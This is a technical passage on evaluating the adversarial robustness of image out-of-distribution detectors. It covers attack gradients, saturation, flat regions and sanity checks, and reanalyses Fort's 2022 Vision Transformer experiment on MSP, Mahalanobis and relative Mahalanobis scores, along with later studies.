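The approximation fails for large steps because the gradient changes along the way. In the earlier two-coordinate example, an OOD image at (2, 4) had a squared distance of 16 from the class mean at (2, 0) and a gradient of (0, 8). For a step of one unit toward the mean, the approximation gives a score of 16 − 8 = 8, close to the true score of 9. For a step of nine units in the same direction, it gives 16 − 72 = −56, which is impossible for a squared distance. The step overshoots the mean and lands at (2, −5), where the true score is 25, worse for the attacker than the original 16.

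Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advises against using only the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single large step, because many defences block it almost perfectly and its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

The formula also helps find bugs. A tester can take one very small step, say a tenth of a pixel level, and divide the actual change in s by the predicted change d·ε‖g‖₁. A ratio near 1 means the gradient matches the score. A ratio near −1 means the sign is reversed, and a ratio near 0 means the gradient was computed from something other than the score. If many pixels are already at 0 or 1, the sum in ‖g‖₁ should include only those that can still move in the required direction.

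*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a related check for classifiers, plotting the loss under FGSM against ε and taking a linear rise as evidence that the gradients are sound. For a detector, the corresponding plot is s against ε, and its initial slope should be −‖g‖₁ for OOD→ID.

### What the gradient passes through

The pixels may pass through a resizing step, a normalisation step, the encoder and the score formula before they produce a score. Automatic differentiation handles all of these steps if every operation is differentiable and part of the same computation. For example, Fort differentiated through the resizing step when he attacked CIFAR images at their original resolution.

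The last part of the path depends on the score. In the table, k is the top class, j is any other class, and c is the class whose mean is nearest. C₀ and μ₀ are the covariance and mean of the single Gaussian that RMD fits to all ID data.

| Score | Gradient with respect to logits f or embedding z |
|---|---|
| MSP | −pₖ(1 − pₖ) for the top logit, pₖpⱼ for each other logit |
| Energy, T = 1 | −p for each logit, where p is that class's probability |
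| MD | 2C⁻¹(z − μ_c) |
| RMD | 2C⁻¹(z − μ_c) − 2C₀⁻¹(z − μ₀) |

For MD and RMD, the means and covariances come from the training data and stay fixed during the attack. The nearest class c can change, so the code has to find it again at every step. Following only the nearest class can miss a lower score near another class mean, so a thorough tester can run a separate attack towards each of several classes and keep the lowest score. If the detector scales embeddings to equal length, the gradient has to pass through that scaling too.

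MD and RMD can need different attacks. At the point (2, 4) in the two-coordinate example, the MD gradient is (0, 8). Subtracting the gradient of the background distance, (0.8, 8), gives an RMD gradient of (−0.8, 0). The two gradients are perpendicular, and a step down the MD gradient that lowers MD from 16 to 9 leaves RMD unchanged.

An averaged ensemble scores an image with N detectors and takes the mean. Its gradient is the mean of the members' gradients, so only the scoring function in the attack code changes, as Fort points out. The first-order formula shows why averaging might help the defender. If two detectors have gradients (4, −2) and (2, 2) at the same image, their L1 norms are 6 and 4, which average 5. The mean gradient is (3, 0), whose norm is only 3, because the second pixel's effects on the two scores have opposite signs and cancel. The norm of the mean cannot exceed the mean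 of the norms. The benefit disappears if the members' gradients agree, or if one member's scores are so much larger that it dominates the average.

### Objectives that stand in for the score

Published attacks often follow the gradient of a quantity related to the score. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* gives two algorithms that do this, one for softmax scores and one for Mahalanobis scores.

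For ID→OOD, the softmax algorithm lowers the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the softmax output. For OOD→ID, it lowers the entropy.

The Mahalanobis detector in that paper measures the distance at several layers of the network and combines the results with logistic regression into a probability p that the image is ID. The attack treats the detector as a two-class classifier and tries to cause misclassification by raising −log p for an ID image and −log(1 − p) for an OOD image. It leaves out the small step that the detector applies to each image before scoring, so the gradient is approximate. With CIFAR-10 as ID and ε = 1/255, attacking both ID and OOD images lowered the average AUROC from 91.61% to 10.34% for MSP, and from 88.53% to 32.54% for the Mahalanobis detector. The smaller drop for the Mahalanobis detector may be partly due to the approximate gradient.

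Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their standard attack as targeting entropy, but their pseudocode uses the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution in both directions. In terms of the logits of K classes, this is

log ∑ₖ exp(fₖ) − (1/K) ∑ₖ fₖ

The attack raises this quantity for OOD→ID and lowers it for ID→OOD. It is not quite the same as confidence, as three classes are enough to show:

| Logits | Cross-entropy with uniform | Entropy | Top probability |
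|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 3.02 | 0.13 | 0.976 |
| (3, 3, −6) | 3.69 | 0.69 | 0.500 |

The second row has a higher value on this objective, so an OOD→ID attack favors it, even though the classifier is undecided between two classes there and MSP would give a more OOD score. Pushing one unlikely class even lower is enough to raise the objective. The attack clearly works on undefended models, but against a hardened one it may use part of its budget on changes that don't help. A cautious tester would also run the attack on entropy or MSP and keep the better result for each image.

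The mismatch is larger for RMD, which doesn't depend on how evenly the probabilities are spread. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their attack "non-optimal" for RMD and warn that it may overestimate robustness. They didn't run a better one because this attack already lowered RMD's AUROC substantially, from 83.23% to 74.39% for OOD→ID. This drop proves that RMD is vulnerable, but it can't be used to compare RMD with other scores, since an attack on RMD itself could well lower the AUROC further.

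### Saturated probabilities

The gradient of the top probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. An attack that steps along the raw gradient therefore almost stops moving when p is close to 1.

Taking the sign of the gradient solves this problem until rounding interferes, since a tiny gradient has the same sign as a large one. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit is about 17 above the combined value of the others. The computed gradient for the top logit is then zero, while the gradients for the other logits are tiny but not zero. The sign step scales these up to full size, so the attack follows a direction that ignores the top logit. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at a much smaller gap.

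Saturation is worst for ID→OOD attacks because they start from ID images, which the classifier is often almost certain about. In OOD→ID attacks, saturation usually appears late, after the attack has made the classifier confident.

The remedy is to attack the logits. A good objective for MSP is

J = −[fₖ − log ∑_{j≠k} exp(fⱼ)]

The expression in brackets equals log(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)), so J ranks images exactly as MSP does. The gradient of J with respect to the top logit is always −1. Replacing p with log p is not enough, because the gradient of log p with respect to that logit is 1 − p, which also vanishes as p approaches 1.

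The cross-entropy with the uniform distribution also avoids saturation, so it is a sensible choice for ID→OOD despite its flaws. With ten classes and p = 0.999, its gradient for the top logit is p − 1/10 = 0.899, while the gradient of the entropy is only about 0.009 if the other nine classes share the rest equally. The Mahalanobis attack from 2020 saturates like MSP, because an ID image that the detector firmly accepts has p close to 1, where −log p is nearly flat. Attacking the weighted sum of distances inside the logistic function avoids this.

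The energy score rarely has this problem because its gradient weights always add up to −1, however confident the classifier is. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* includes an attack that rescales the logits for a similar reason, and reports that such attacks work on some defences whose gradients mislead ordinary attacks.

Rounding can also distort the AUROC. If attacked OOD images and ID images all have a top probability of exactly 1, the usual calculation counts each tie as half a win for the detector and returns 50%, even if the attacked images would look more ID than the real ID images at higher precision. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* proposes a "conservative" AUROC that gives no credit for ties. The two versions agreed for every model in the paper, but the paper mentions other models for which they differed.

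### Flat regions

Sometimes small changes to the pixels don't change the logits, and a better objective can't help. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If every unit in a layer receives a negative input, small changes to the image have no effect on anything after that layer. The gradient is exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD's steps don't change the image.

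Flat regions are mainly a problem for OOD images. A working classifier has to respond to differences between ID images, so it is unlikely to be flat in every direction around one. But it can be flat around an OOD image, and training it to have low confidence on outliers may encourage this.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* met the problem on MNIST. The paper trains models, called GOOD, to keep a computed upper bound on confidence low in the whole region around each outlier. With ε = 0.3, a normal random start often moved the image straight into a flat region. The authors made several changes to the attack:

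- They started Auto-PGD within 0.01 of the original image instead of anywhere within 0.3.
- They added a second attack that starts by increasing the contrast as far as the budget allows. Pixel values above 0.7 become 1, and all others fall by 0.3, or to 0 if they are smaller than that. These images were more likely to have a usable gradient.
- From there they ran 200 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. The first step size was 0.1. After a step that failed to raise confidence, the attack went back and halved the step size, and after a successful step it multiplied the size by 1.1. Going back matters because one bad step can land in a flat region with no gradient to lead out.
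- They also started this attack from the best images they had found against each of the other models.

CEDA, one of the comparison models, looked much more robust without these transferred images. Outlier Exposure, which uses a very similar training objective, did not show the same effect, so a tester can't tell from the training method alone whether transfer attacks are necessary.

The paper can also check its attacks against a guarantee. Interval bound propagation computes an upper bound on the confidence within the perturbation budget, which gives a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within that budget. For the GOOD₁₀₀ model with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the attacked AUROC was 54.7% and the guaranteed AUROC was 54.2%, so a better attack could lower it by at most 0.5 points. For GOOD₁₀₀ with MNIST as ID and handwritten letters as OOD, the attacked AUROC was 53.8% and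 the guaranteed AUROC was 3.3%. This gap could come from a weak attack or a loose bound, so the true worst case could be anywhere between the two figures.

Most detectors come without such a bound. For these, the tester should at least report how many images have a gradient of exactly zero at the start of the attack.

### Wrong signs, wrong units and broken gradients

A reversed sign is easy to spot if the code returns the last image, because the attack then raises the AUROC above its clean value. It is harder to spot if the code keeps the best image. Every step moves the score in the wrong direction, so the code keeps the original image or a random start that happened to help the attack. The AUROC barely changes, and the detector looks almost perfectly robust. The one-step ratio test reveals the error, as does a plot of s over the steps of a single attack.

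Setting the attack budget in the wrong units is a harder error to notice. Most encoders expect normalised images, with the mean subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by the standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 in normalised units is only 2/255 in pixel values. Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid this by converting the normalised OpenOOD images back to the 0 to 1 range, attacking them there, and normalising them again for the detector.

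Preprocessing can also break the gradient. For example, rounding pixel values to 256 levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists such "shattered" gradients, which non-differentiable operations or numerical errors can cause, as one form of gradient masking. Masking makes the gradients less useful to an attacker, although the model may be just as vulnerable. A common workaround is to apply the real operation when computing the score but treat it as leaving the input unchanged when computing the gradient. For the small step that ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector apply to each image, an attack can recompute the step each time but treat it as a constant when computing the gradient, as Gursoy and Mansard did with TriScore's divisor.

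Randomness in the detector makes the gradient noisy. ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues, adds random noise to 25 copies of the image, scores each copy with an ordinary score such as MSP, and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. The main experiments take the gradient from the ordinary score, which is an easier test than an attack on ROSS itself. An attacker with full access would differentiate the combined score and average the gradient over many draws of the noise. The paper's appendix discusses adaptive attacks.

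An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file can't use fractional pixel values, so the tester should round the attacked image to 256 levels, check that it is still within the budget, and score it again with the complete detector.

### Checks before trusting the result

More steps and a larger ε should never help the detector. Any perturbation within 3/255 is also within 4/255, so the best attack at the larger budget is at least as strong. Published results sometimes break this rule. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, raising ε from 3/255 to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 increases the AUROC of the paper's own defence, ALOE, from 73.46% to 75.52%, and that of a variant called AOE from 54.43% to 59.16%. The 4/255 figures, at least, must therefore overstate robustness. Each experiment was run once, and the attack used ten steps and kept the last image. Any of these choices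 could explain the rise.

The runs in such a comparison have to be independent. If the attack at 4/255 starts from the best image found at 3/255, the AUROC can't rise, so the check can't reveal a problem. An attack stuck in a flat region also passes the check, because its result never changes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide, calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following them blindly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) says that evaluations can overestimate robustness even when they follow the guidelines, and proposes six measures that detect failed attacks automatically from how the optimisation ran. The list below adapts the usual checks to detectors. Several of the figures are from *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), which reports a classifier's accuracy under attack, so a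 lower figure means a stronger attack.

1. One very small step changes s by about ε‖g‖₁, in the intended direction.
2. Many steps beat one step. The classifier's accuracy was 76.81% after one step and 44.83% after 40.
3. Doubling the number of steps never helps the detector, and eventually makes almost no difference.
4. A larger ε never helps the detector. The classifier's accuracy fell from 44.83% at 8/255 to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% as ε doubled three times.
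5. With no limit on ε, every OOD image passes, since the attacker could replace it with an ID image. If some still fail, the attack is at fault.
6. Attacks without the detector's gradients do no better than the white-box attack. For the classifier, 100,000 random points around each image that PGD had failed on produced no successful attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran Square Attack, which searches by trial and error, on their detector with CIFAR-100 as OOD. It left an AUROC of 78.39%, against 67.93% for PGD.
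7. Few images have a gradient of exactly zero, and new random starts change the result very little.
8. The final scores come from the complete detector, including its preprocessing, on images that are within the budget in pixel values.

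## The 2022 test on a Vision Transformer, step by step

In January 2022, Fort attacked what was then the best published detector for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The models are now dated, but the experiment is still worth following closely because it is simple, the paper gives most of its settings, and later authors have read more into its RMD result than the numbers support.

### A detector on a par with a person

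The encoder was ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer that divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It had learned from ImageNet-21k, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as near-OOD, MD on its embeddings had a clean AUROC of 97.98%. (The text of the paper credits this figure to an ensemble, but the tables and captions give it for the single ViT-L/16.)

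Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the best AUROC on this task from about 85% to 96% with a pretrained transformer. For a human comparison, one of them sorted 3,780 images over three sessions by clicking on those that belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, averaging an AUROC of 95.90%.

That benchmark is rough because it comes from one person, who knew the names of the ten classes, while the detector had no information about CIFAR-10. But each click gave only a yes-or-no answer, and a person who could also say how sure they were might have scored higher. Fort and colleagues don't claim that 96% is the human limit. Some of the detector's worst mistakes were reasonable. The CIFAR-10 images it scored as most normal included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer.

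By 2022 the task looked nearly solved on clean inputs, and *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) has since reached 98.30% with a single transformer. Fort asked whether embeddings this good also make the score hard to manipulate.

### Thirteen small steps

Fort perturbed 128 CIFAR-10 test images to lower their OOD scores and left the CIFAR-100 images clean. The encoder takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so he enlarged the CIFAR images first and perturbed the enlarged versions. The attack then went as follows:

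1. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.
2. Move every pixel value by 3 × 10⁻⁴ along the sign of the gradient, in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Record the new score and the largest change to any pixel value so far.
4. Repeat for 30 steps.

A pixel reaches a budget of 1/255, about 0.0039, after 13.07 steps in the same direction. No step lands exactly on that value, so Fort interpolated linearly between the recorded points for each image to get the score at 1/255. He then compared the 128 interpolated scores with the clean ID scores to compute the AUROC.

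The paper calls this procedure FGSM, but it takes many steps and is closer to PGD without the projection. Fort let the perturbation grow and measured it along the way, so one run per image gives results for every perturbation size up to 30 × 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2.3/255.

Under the 1/255 reading, a pixel reaches the limit of its allowed change only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all thirteen steps. If the sign reverses even once, the pixel ends up short of the limit. PGD with a budget of 1/255 would take more steps, holding some pixels at the limit while the others continued to change, and would probably find lower scores.

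The paper's notation could also mislead anyone reproducing the experiment. Fort uses ε for the step size, not the budget, so the captions that give ε = 10⁻⁴ beside a dramatic change of score describe a step of about 1/39 of a pixel level, and the total change to the image was larger. The printed update uses the gradient itself, but the experiments use its sign. The sign mismatch between the MD formula and its plots affects RMD too.

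### What happened to the three scores

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% | 66.80 |
| MD | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| RMD | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |

A change of one pixel level was enough to make MSP and MD rank the typical attacked image as more normal than a real CIFAR-100 image. A person would hardly notice such a change, so the human figure of about 96% would presumably not have changed.

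One of Fort's examples shows how an AUROC can fall below 50%. An airplane image from CIFAR-10 started with an MD of about 2,800, typical for its dataset, and the attack lowered it to about 600. The ID images, from CIFAR-100, typically score about 1,000, and few score as low as the attacked airplane image.

RMD kept much more of its performance, and Fort recommends it as an easy partial fix. But 71.84% is still poor performance, and it is lower than the 81.01% that Ren and colleagues got from RMD on clean images with a network that had no pretraining. The attack therefore removed more performance than large-scale pretraining had added. Fort doesn't report how many attacked images would pass at a fixed threshold, which someone running the detector would need to know.

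### Averaging two encoders

Fort then averaged the scores of two encoders, a ViT-L/16 and a hybrid that puts a ResNet-50 in front of a transformer (R50+ViT-L/32). Both took 224 × 224 pixel images. The attack followed the gradient of the average score, so the attacker had to know both encoders.

| Detector | MD before | MD at 1/255 | RMD before | RMD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 97.72% | 56.14% | 96.92% | 69.82% |
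| R50+ViT-L/32 | 96.95% | 54.94% | 97.09% | 68.53% |
| Both, averaged | 97.91% | 68.67% | 97.69% | 78.64% |

The paper lists the last drop, for the RMD ensemble, as 9.05 points, but the table's other figures give 97.69 − 78.64 = 19.05. Most likely a digit is missing, though the error could instead be in the attacked AUROC, since a value of 88.64% would give a drop of 9.05. Anyone who quotes "a loss of only 9%" for this ensemble is probably understating the loss by about half.

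Averaging added 12.5 points for MD and 8.8 for RMD over the better single encoder in the ensemble, which is the fair comparison. The 41.33% in the earlier table comes from a different version of ViT-L/16 with larger input images, so comparing the MD ensemble's 68.67% with it would make the benefit look more than twice as large.

The same table weakens the case for RMD a little. Its lead over MD under attack was 30.5 points on the first encoder but only 13.7 on the smaller-input ViT-L/16 and 13.6 on the hybrid. RMD's result was nearly the same on the two versions of ViT-L/16 (71.84% and 69.82%), so most of the difference comes from MD, which did unusually badly on the first.

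### How much 128 images can settle

The AUROC is the average, over the attacked images, of the share of ID images that each one outscores. That share lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error for 128 images is at most 0.5/√128, or 4.4 points. (This ignores the sampling error from the ID images, which is small if there are thousands of them.) RMD's 30-point lead over MD is far too large to be chance. The 8.8-point difference that the ensemble makes for RMD is less certain, because two independent samples of this size could differ by that much, although using the same images for both detectors would reduce the error. Each encoder is also a single trained model, and the paper has no repeated runs.

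The attack settings are a bigger concern. Fort calls his step size "arbitrarily chosen". His example images used a smaller step, 10⁻⁴, but he doesn't compare AUROCs at the two sizes. Each attack started from the clean image, without random restarts, and the result is the score at the 1/255 mark, even if an earlier step had found a lower one. These choices make the attack weaker than it could be. The main finding still holds, because a stronger attack would only make the detectors look worse. But the ranking of the scores could be wrong, because one step size may suit MD better than RMD. If the attack had nearly converged on one score but not the other, it would produce a gap like Fort's without any real difference in robustness.

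The tables cover attacks on OOD images only. The paper also shows one ID→OOD attack, which raised the MD of a crab photograph from about 1,000 to 2,800, but it gives no AUROC for such attacks.

### Later attacks on RMD

No published test seems to repeat this comparison exactly with a stronger attack. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It runs PGD on a Vision Transformer's scores, with larger budgets and a random start. The table gives AUROCs after OOD→ID attacks. Fort's row is for CIFAR-10 alone, while the other rows average over seven or eight OOD datasets, both near and far.

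| Test | ID data | Budget | Steps | MSP | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | 13 | 27.5% | 41.3% | 71.8% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 10 | 15.7% | 32.7% | 37.1% |
| Same | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 10 | 12.9% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Same | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 10 | 28.0% | 57.1% | 49.3% |
| Same | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 17.2% | 49.5% | 44.6% |
| Same | Tiny ImageNet | 4/255 | 100 | 4.0% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

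MSP comes last in every row, as it does in Fort's ranking. But RMD's lead over MD shrinks to between four and eight points with CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet as ID, and MD is ahead with CIFAR-10 as ID. On Fort's pair of datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, RMD fell from 94.8% to 48.5% at 8/255. When the attacker also raised the scores of the ID images, RMD fell to 5.8%.

These figures probably still overstate the detectors' robustness. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered RMD's AUROC by only one point with CIFAR-100 as ID, which is odd for an undefended network. At the larger budget, the ten-step attack moves each pixel by 2/255 per step, about 26 times as far as one of Fort's steps, and could easily overshoot the lowest scores. The only test with 100 steps produced the lowest AUROCs in the table for all three scores, though it also used different ID data.

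The claim that RMD is a robust detector has nevertheless entered the literature. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues presents it as Fort's solution, a score that can handle OOD inputs "even in the presence of adversarial perturbations", although Fort wrote that stronger measures would probably be necessary. Later comparisons rarely help settle whether RMD is robust. *RODEO* (2025), for instance, tries RMD among other scores but reports only the best one for each competing method.

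*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives further evidence against MD, using heavily perturbed images and a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, an MD detector caught all the perturbed images when the attacker ignored it. Adding a small penalty on MD to the attack's objective cut detection to zero. The images also got past a second MD detector fitted to separate data. An attacker with the encoder can therefore estimate the class means and covariance from other data, so keeping them secret gives little protection.

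### Why RMD might be harder to attack

Fort explains this in one sentence, saying that his result agrees with the greater stability of RMD in earlier work. But Ren and colleagues reported stability over the course of training. In their experiment on a network for bacterial DNA, which did not involve changes to the input, MD's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10% as training went on, while RMD's rose and levelled off.

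A better explanation starts from what RMD subtracts. The covariance C₀ of all the ID embeddings equals C + B, where C is the covariance within classes and B the covariance of the class means. With c for the nearest class, some algebra turns the gradient of RMD into

∇_z s = 2C⁻¹[ B C₀⁻¹(z − μ₀) − (μ_c − μ₀) ]

Both terms in the brackets are combinations of the differences between class means and the overall mean. With K classes, these differences span at most K − 1 directions. RMD on CIFAR-100 therefore depends on at most 99 directions of the embedding, while MD depends on all 1,024 coordinates of the ViT-L/16 embedding.

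An attacker can therefore lower MD in a way that doesn't work on RMD. Averaged over the training images, the MD to an image's own class is exactly the number of coordinates, 1,024, which fits the typical ID score of about 1,000 in Fort's plots. This distance comes from ordinary variation, which every real image has. An attack can remove some of that variation and push an image below the normal ID range, as happened to the airplane that ended at 600. RMD subtracts the same average of 1,024, so ordinary variation in the other 925 directions cancels out.

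Attacks that make ID images look OOD also fit this account well. An attacker can raise an ID image's MD by moving its embedding along any low-variance direction. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ID images with a budget of 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the attack cut MD's AUROC from 95.1% to 5.3%, but RMD's only from 91.5% to 36.5%. With CIFAR-10 as ID, AUROC after the attack was 13.6% for MD and 42.7% for RMD. RMD's advantage is larger and more consistent for these attacks than for OOD→ID attacks.

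But the number of directions can't be the whole explanation. MSP was the least robust of the three scores, yet it is also limited to 99 directions, because it depends only on the differences between 100 logits, each a linear function of the embedding. Ren and colleagues also suspected that fine-tuning already removes most of the irrelevant variation from clean embeddings, so RMD would have less to cancel on an encoder like Fort's. Fort found little or no advantage for RMD on house numbers.

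Embedding length might also explain Fort's gap. Müller and Hein showed that variation in length makes MD less reliable on clean images, and an attack might exploit this by changing the length of the embedding. Nobody has tested this explanation. A tester could scale all embeddings to the same length, refit both detectors and see whether the gap narrows.

The cancellation explanation is even easier to check. Since MD for a given class is the sum of RMD and the background distance MD₀, a tester can attack MD and record all three. If most of the fall in MD comes from MD₀, the attack is mainly removing variation that RMD subtracts out. If most of it comes from RMD, attacking MD already damages RMD, and a poorly tuned attack becomes the more likely reason for RMD's good result. Poor tuning needs a separate test, which attacks each score with several step sizes and random starts until more effort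 stops lowering either AUROC.

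## Choosing test inputs: are near-OOD inputs the most vulnerable?

Fort's comparison of MSP, MD and RMD used near-OOD images from CIFAR-10. A tester has to choose which OOD images to attack. In published results, near-OOD images are the most vulnerable for some detectors but not for others, although one might expect them to be the most vulnerable in general because they are already close to passing as in-distribution. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure vulnerability differently.

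### Three meanings of "most vulnerable"

A set of OOD images can be the most vulnerable in three senses:

- It has the lowest AUROC after the attack.
- Its AUROC falls furthest.
- Its images need the smallest perturbation to get below the threshold τ.

These can differ on which set is more vulnerable, even when the attack affects every image equally. Suppose the scores of ID images and of each OOD set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the OOD mean is d above the ID mean, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the table, d is 1 for the near set and 3 for the far set, and the attack lowers every OOD score by the same amount.

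| Drop in every OOD score | Near AUROC | Near fall | Far AUROC | Far fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 76.0% | | 98.3% | |
| 1 | 50.0% | 26.0 | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 75.8 | 7.9% | 90.4 |

The near set has the lower AUROC in every row, and its typical image is always two units closer to τ. But the weaker attack lowers AUROC more on the near set, while the stronger attack lowers it more on the far set. The near set's AUROC can fall by at most 76 points, so a strong enough attack always causes a larger fall on the far set. In this example, that happens once the drop in score exceeds 4.

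Someone running a detector with a fixed threshold should care most about the smallest perturbation, since it determines which images the detector accepts. The lowest AUROC also reflects weaknesses the detector had before the attack. The fall in AUROC excludes those weaknesses, but it depends heavily on the starting AUROC and the perturbation budget.

### The margin argument

The case for near-OOD inputs rests on their distance from the threshold. To first order, a perturbation with budget ε lowers the score by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the score. The budget needed to get an image accepted is therefore about

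ε* ≈ (s(x) − τ) / ‖g‖₁

The numerator is the image's margin. Karunanayake and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain ATOM, a detector that trains on outliers close to its decision boundary. The boundary has to be far enough from OOD data that a perturbation can't carry an image across it.

Suppose the score is the plain distance to the nearest class mean and τ is 3. The attack has to move a near-OOD image at distance 4 one unit closer, and a far-OOD image at distance 8 five units closer. If ‖g‖₁ is 500 for both images, this takes a budget of 1/500 = 0.002 (about 0.5/255) for the near image and 5/500 = 0.01 (about 2.6/255) for the far one.

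The far image would be the easier target only if its gradient norm were above 2,500. That would require the encoder to amplify pixel changes more than five times as much around the far image as around the near one.

MD complicates this calculation because it is a squared distance. The squared scores are 16 and 64 and the threshold is 9, so the margins become 7 and 55. Squaring also multiplies each gradient by twice the distance, which gives norms of 4,000 and 8,000. The formula then gives budgets of about 0.4/255 and 1.8/255, a ratio of 3.9 instead of 5, although neither the images nor the detector has changed. A tester who compares near and far images this way should take the square root of MD first, because the squared score makes far images look easier to attack than they are.

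The formula is only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the attack changes the input. But if the gradient norm never exceeds L anywhere within the budget, no attack with a budget below (s(x) − τ)/L can succeed. When two images are compared, a larger margin therefore guarantees more protection only if the same L holds around both.

Experiments are needed to tell whether the score is steeper around near-OOD or far-OOD images. Ordinary training fits the encoder to ID images and doesn't directly limit how steep the score can be elsewhere, so the score could be steeper around far-OOD images. It could also be flatter there, since OOD images sometimes lie in regions where the gradient is exactly zero.

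"Near" and "far" describe the content of the images, while the margin depends on their scores. Stoica and colleagues note that far-OOD images are typically easier to detect. In exceptions such as MSP on CIFAR-100, the margin argument would imply that far-OOD images are easier to attack.

Results about which outliers a detector should learn from don't show which test images an attacker can disguise most easily. *RODEO*, for example, retrained two robust detectors, ALOE and ATD, after replacing their training outliers from Tiny ImageNet with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both became worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. The paper also proves, in a simple model with Gaussian data, that the error under a small attack grows as the training outliers move away from the ID data.

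### Fort's test on house numbers

Fort ran the same attack on 128 SVHN images, which are far-OOD for a CIFAR-100 model. He used the same encoder, step size and budget of 1/255 as in his main test.

| Score | OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | CIFAR-10 (near) | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| MD | SVHN (far) | 99.40% | 34.47% | 64.93 |
| RMD | CIFAR-10 (near) | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |
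| RMD | SVHN (far) | 97.19% | 43.22% | 53.97 |

With both scores, AUROC fell further and ended lower for the far-OOD images than for the near-OOD images. Fort compared the two MD results and called them "weak evidence" that far-OOD tasks might be more susceptible.

That caution is right for MD. With 128 images in each set, the standard error of the difference between two AUROCs can be as large as 6.3 points, and the gap after the attack is only 6.9. RMD gives stronger evidence, though Fort doesn't use it for this purpose. Its clean AUROCs were almost equal, at 97.11% and 97.19%, but the attack left them 28.6 points apart. Random variation in which images were chosen can't plausibly explain that gap. The evidence still comes from only one trained encoder, one step size and one dataset of each kind.

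An AUROC below 50% is a poor way to rank the two sets, though, because it mostly measures how far the attack pushes scores past the threshold. If the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, an attacked image whose score drops exactly to the threshold is accepted, even though it still scores higher than 95% of ID images. If every image in a set had that score, the detector would accept them all and the AUROC would be 95%. Pushing the scores lower would reduce the AUROC, but the detector wouldn't accept any more images.

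The AUROC sets a minimum on the share of images the detector accepts. Every rejected image scores higher than at least 95% of ID images, so the accepted share must be at least 1 − AUROC/0.95. For MD, that is at least 56% of the CIFAR-10 images and 63% of the SVHN images. For RMD, it is at least 24% and 54%, respectively. In all four cases, the true share could be as high as 100%, so Fort's results can't show which set had more images accepted or which needed the smaller perturbation.

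The sets may not have differed much in distance. Fort's CIFAR-10 example started with an MD of about 2,800 and his SVHN example with about 3,000, compared with about 1,000 for a typical ID image. House numbers look very different from CIFAR photographs to a person, but this detector gave the two examples similar scores.

With an assumed threshold of 1,500, the margins would be 14.2 and 16.0 after taking square roots. The score would need to be only about 13% steeper around the SVHN image to make that image the easier target, compared with a factor of five in the earlier example. Fort's result is therefore compatible with the margin argument, and shows only that an image whose content is far from the training data isn't always far from the threshold.

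### A survey that reports the opposite

Fort compared near and far inputs only once, and he reported that the far ones were more vulnerable. Karunanayake and colleagues nevertheless cite him in their survey for nearly the opposite claim, that powerful networks such as Vision Transformers remain susceptible to adversarial examples, "particularly generated using near-OOD inputs".

Fort's title and most of his experiments are about near-OOD detection, which may explain the mistake. The survey's summary table lists CIFAR-10 as his only OOD dataset and leaves out SVHN. Readers will more likely take the survey's sentence as a finding about which inputs are most vulnerable, though it could mean only that Fort mostly attacked near-OOD inputs. The claim that near-OOD inputs are more vulnerable needs a different source.

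### Six OOD sets and seven detectors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues report results for each OOD set separately, which most papers on attacks don't. They trained seven detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID and attacked images from two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets, with a budget of 8/255.

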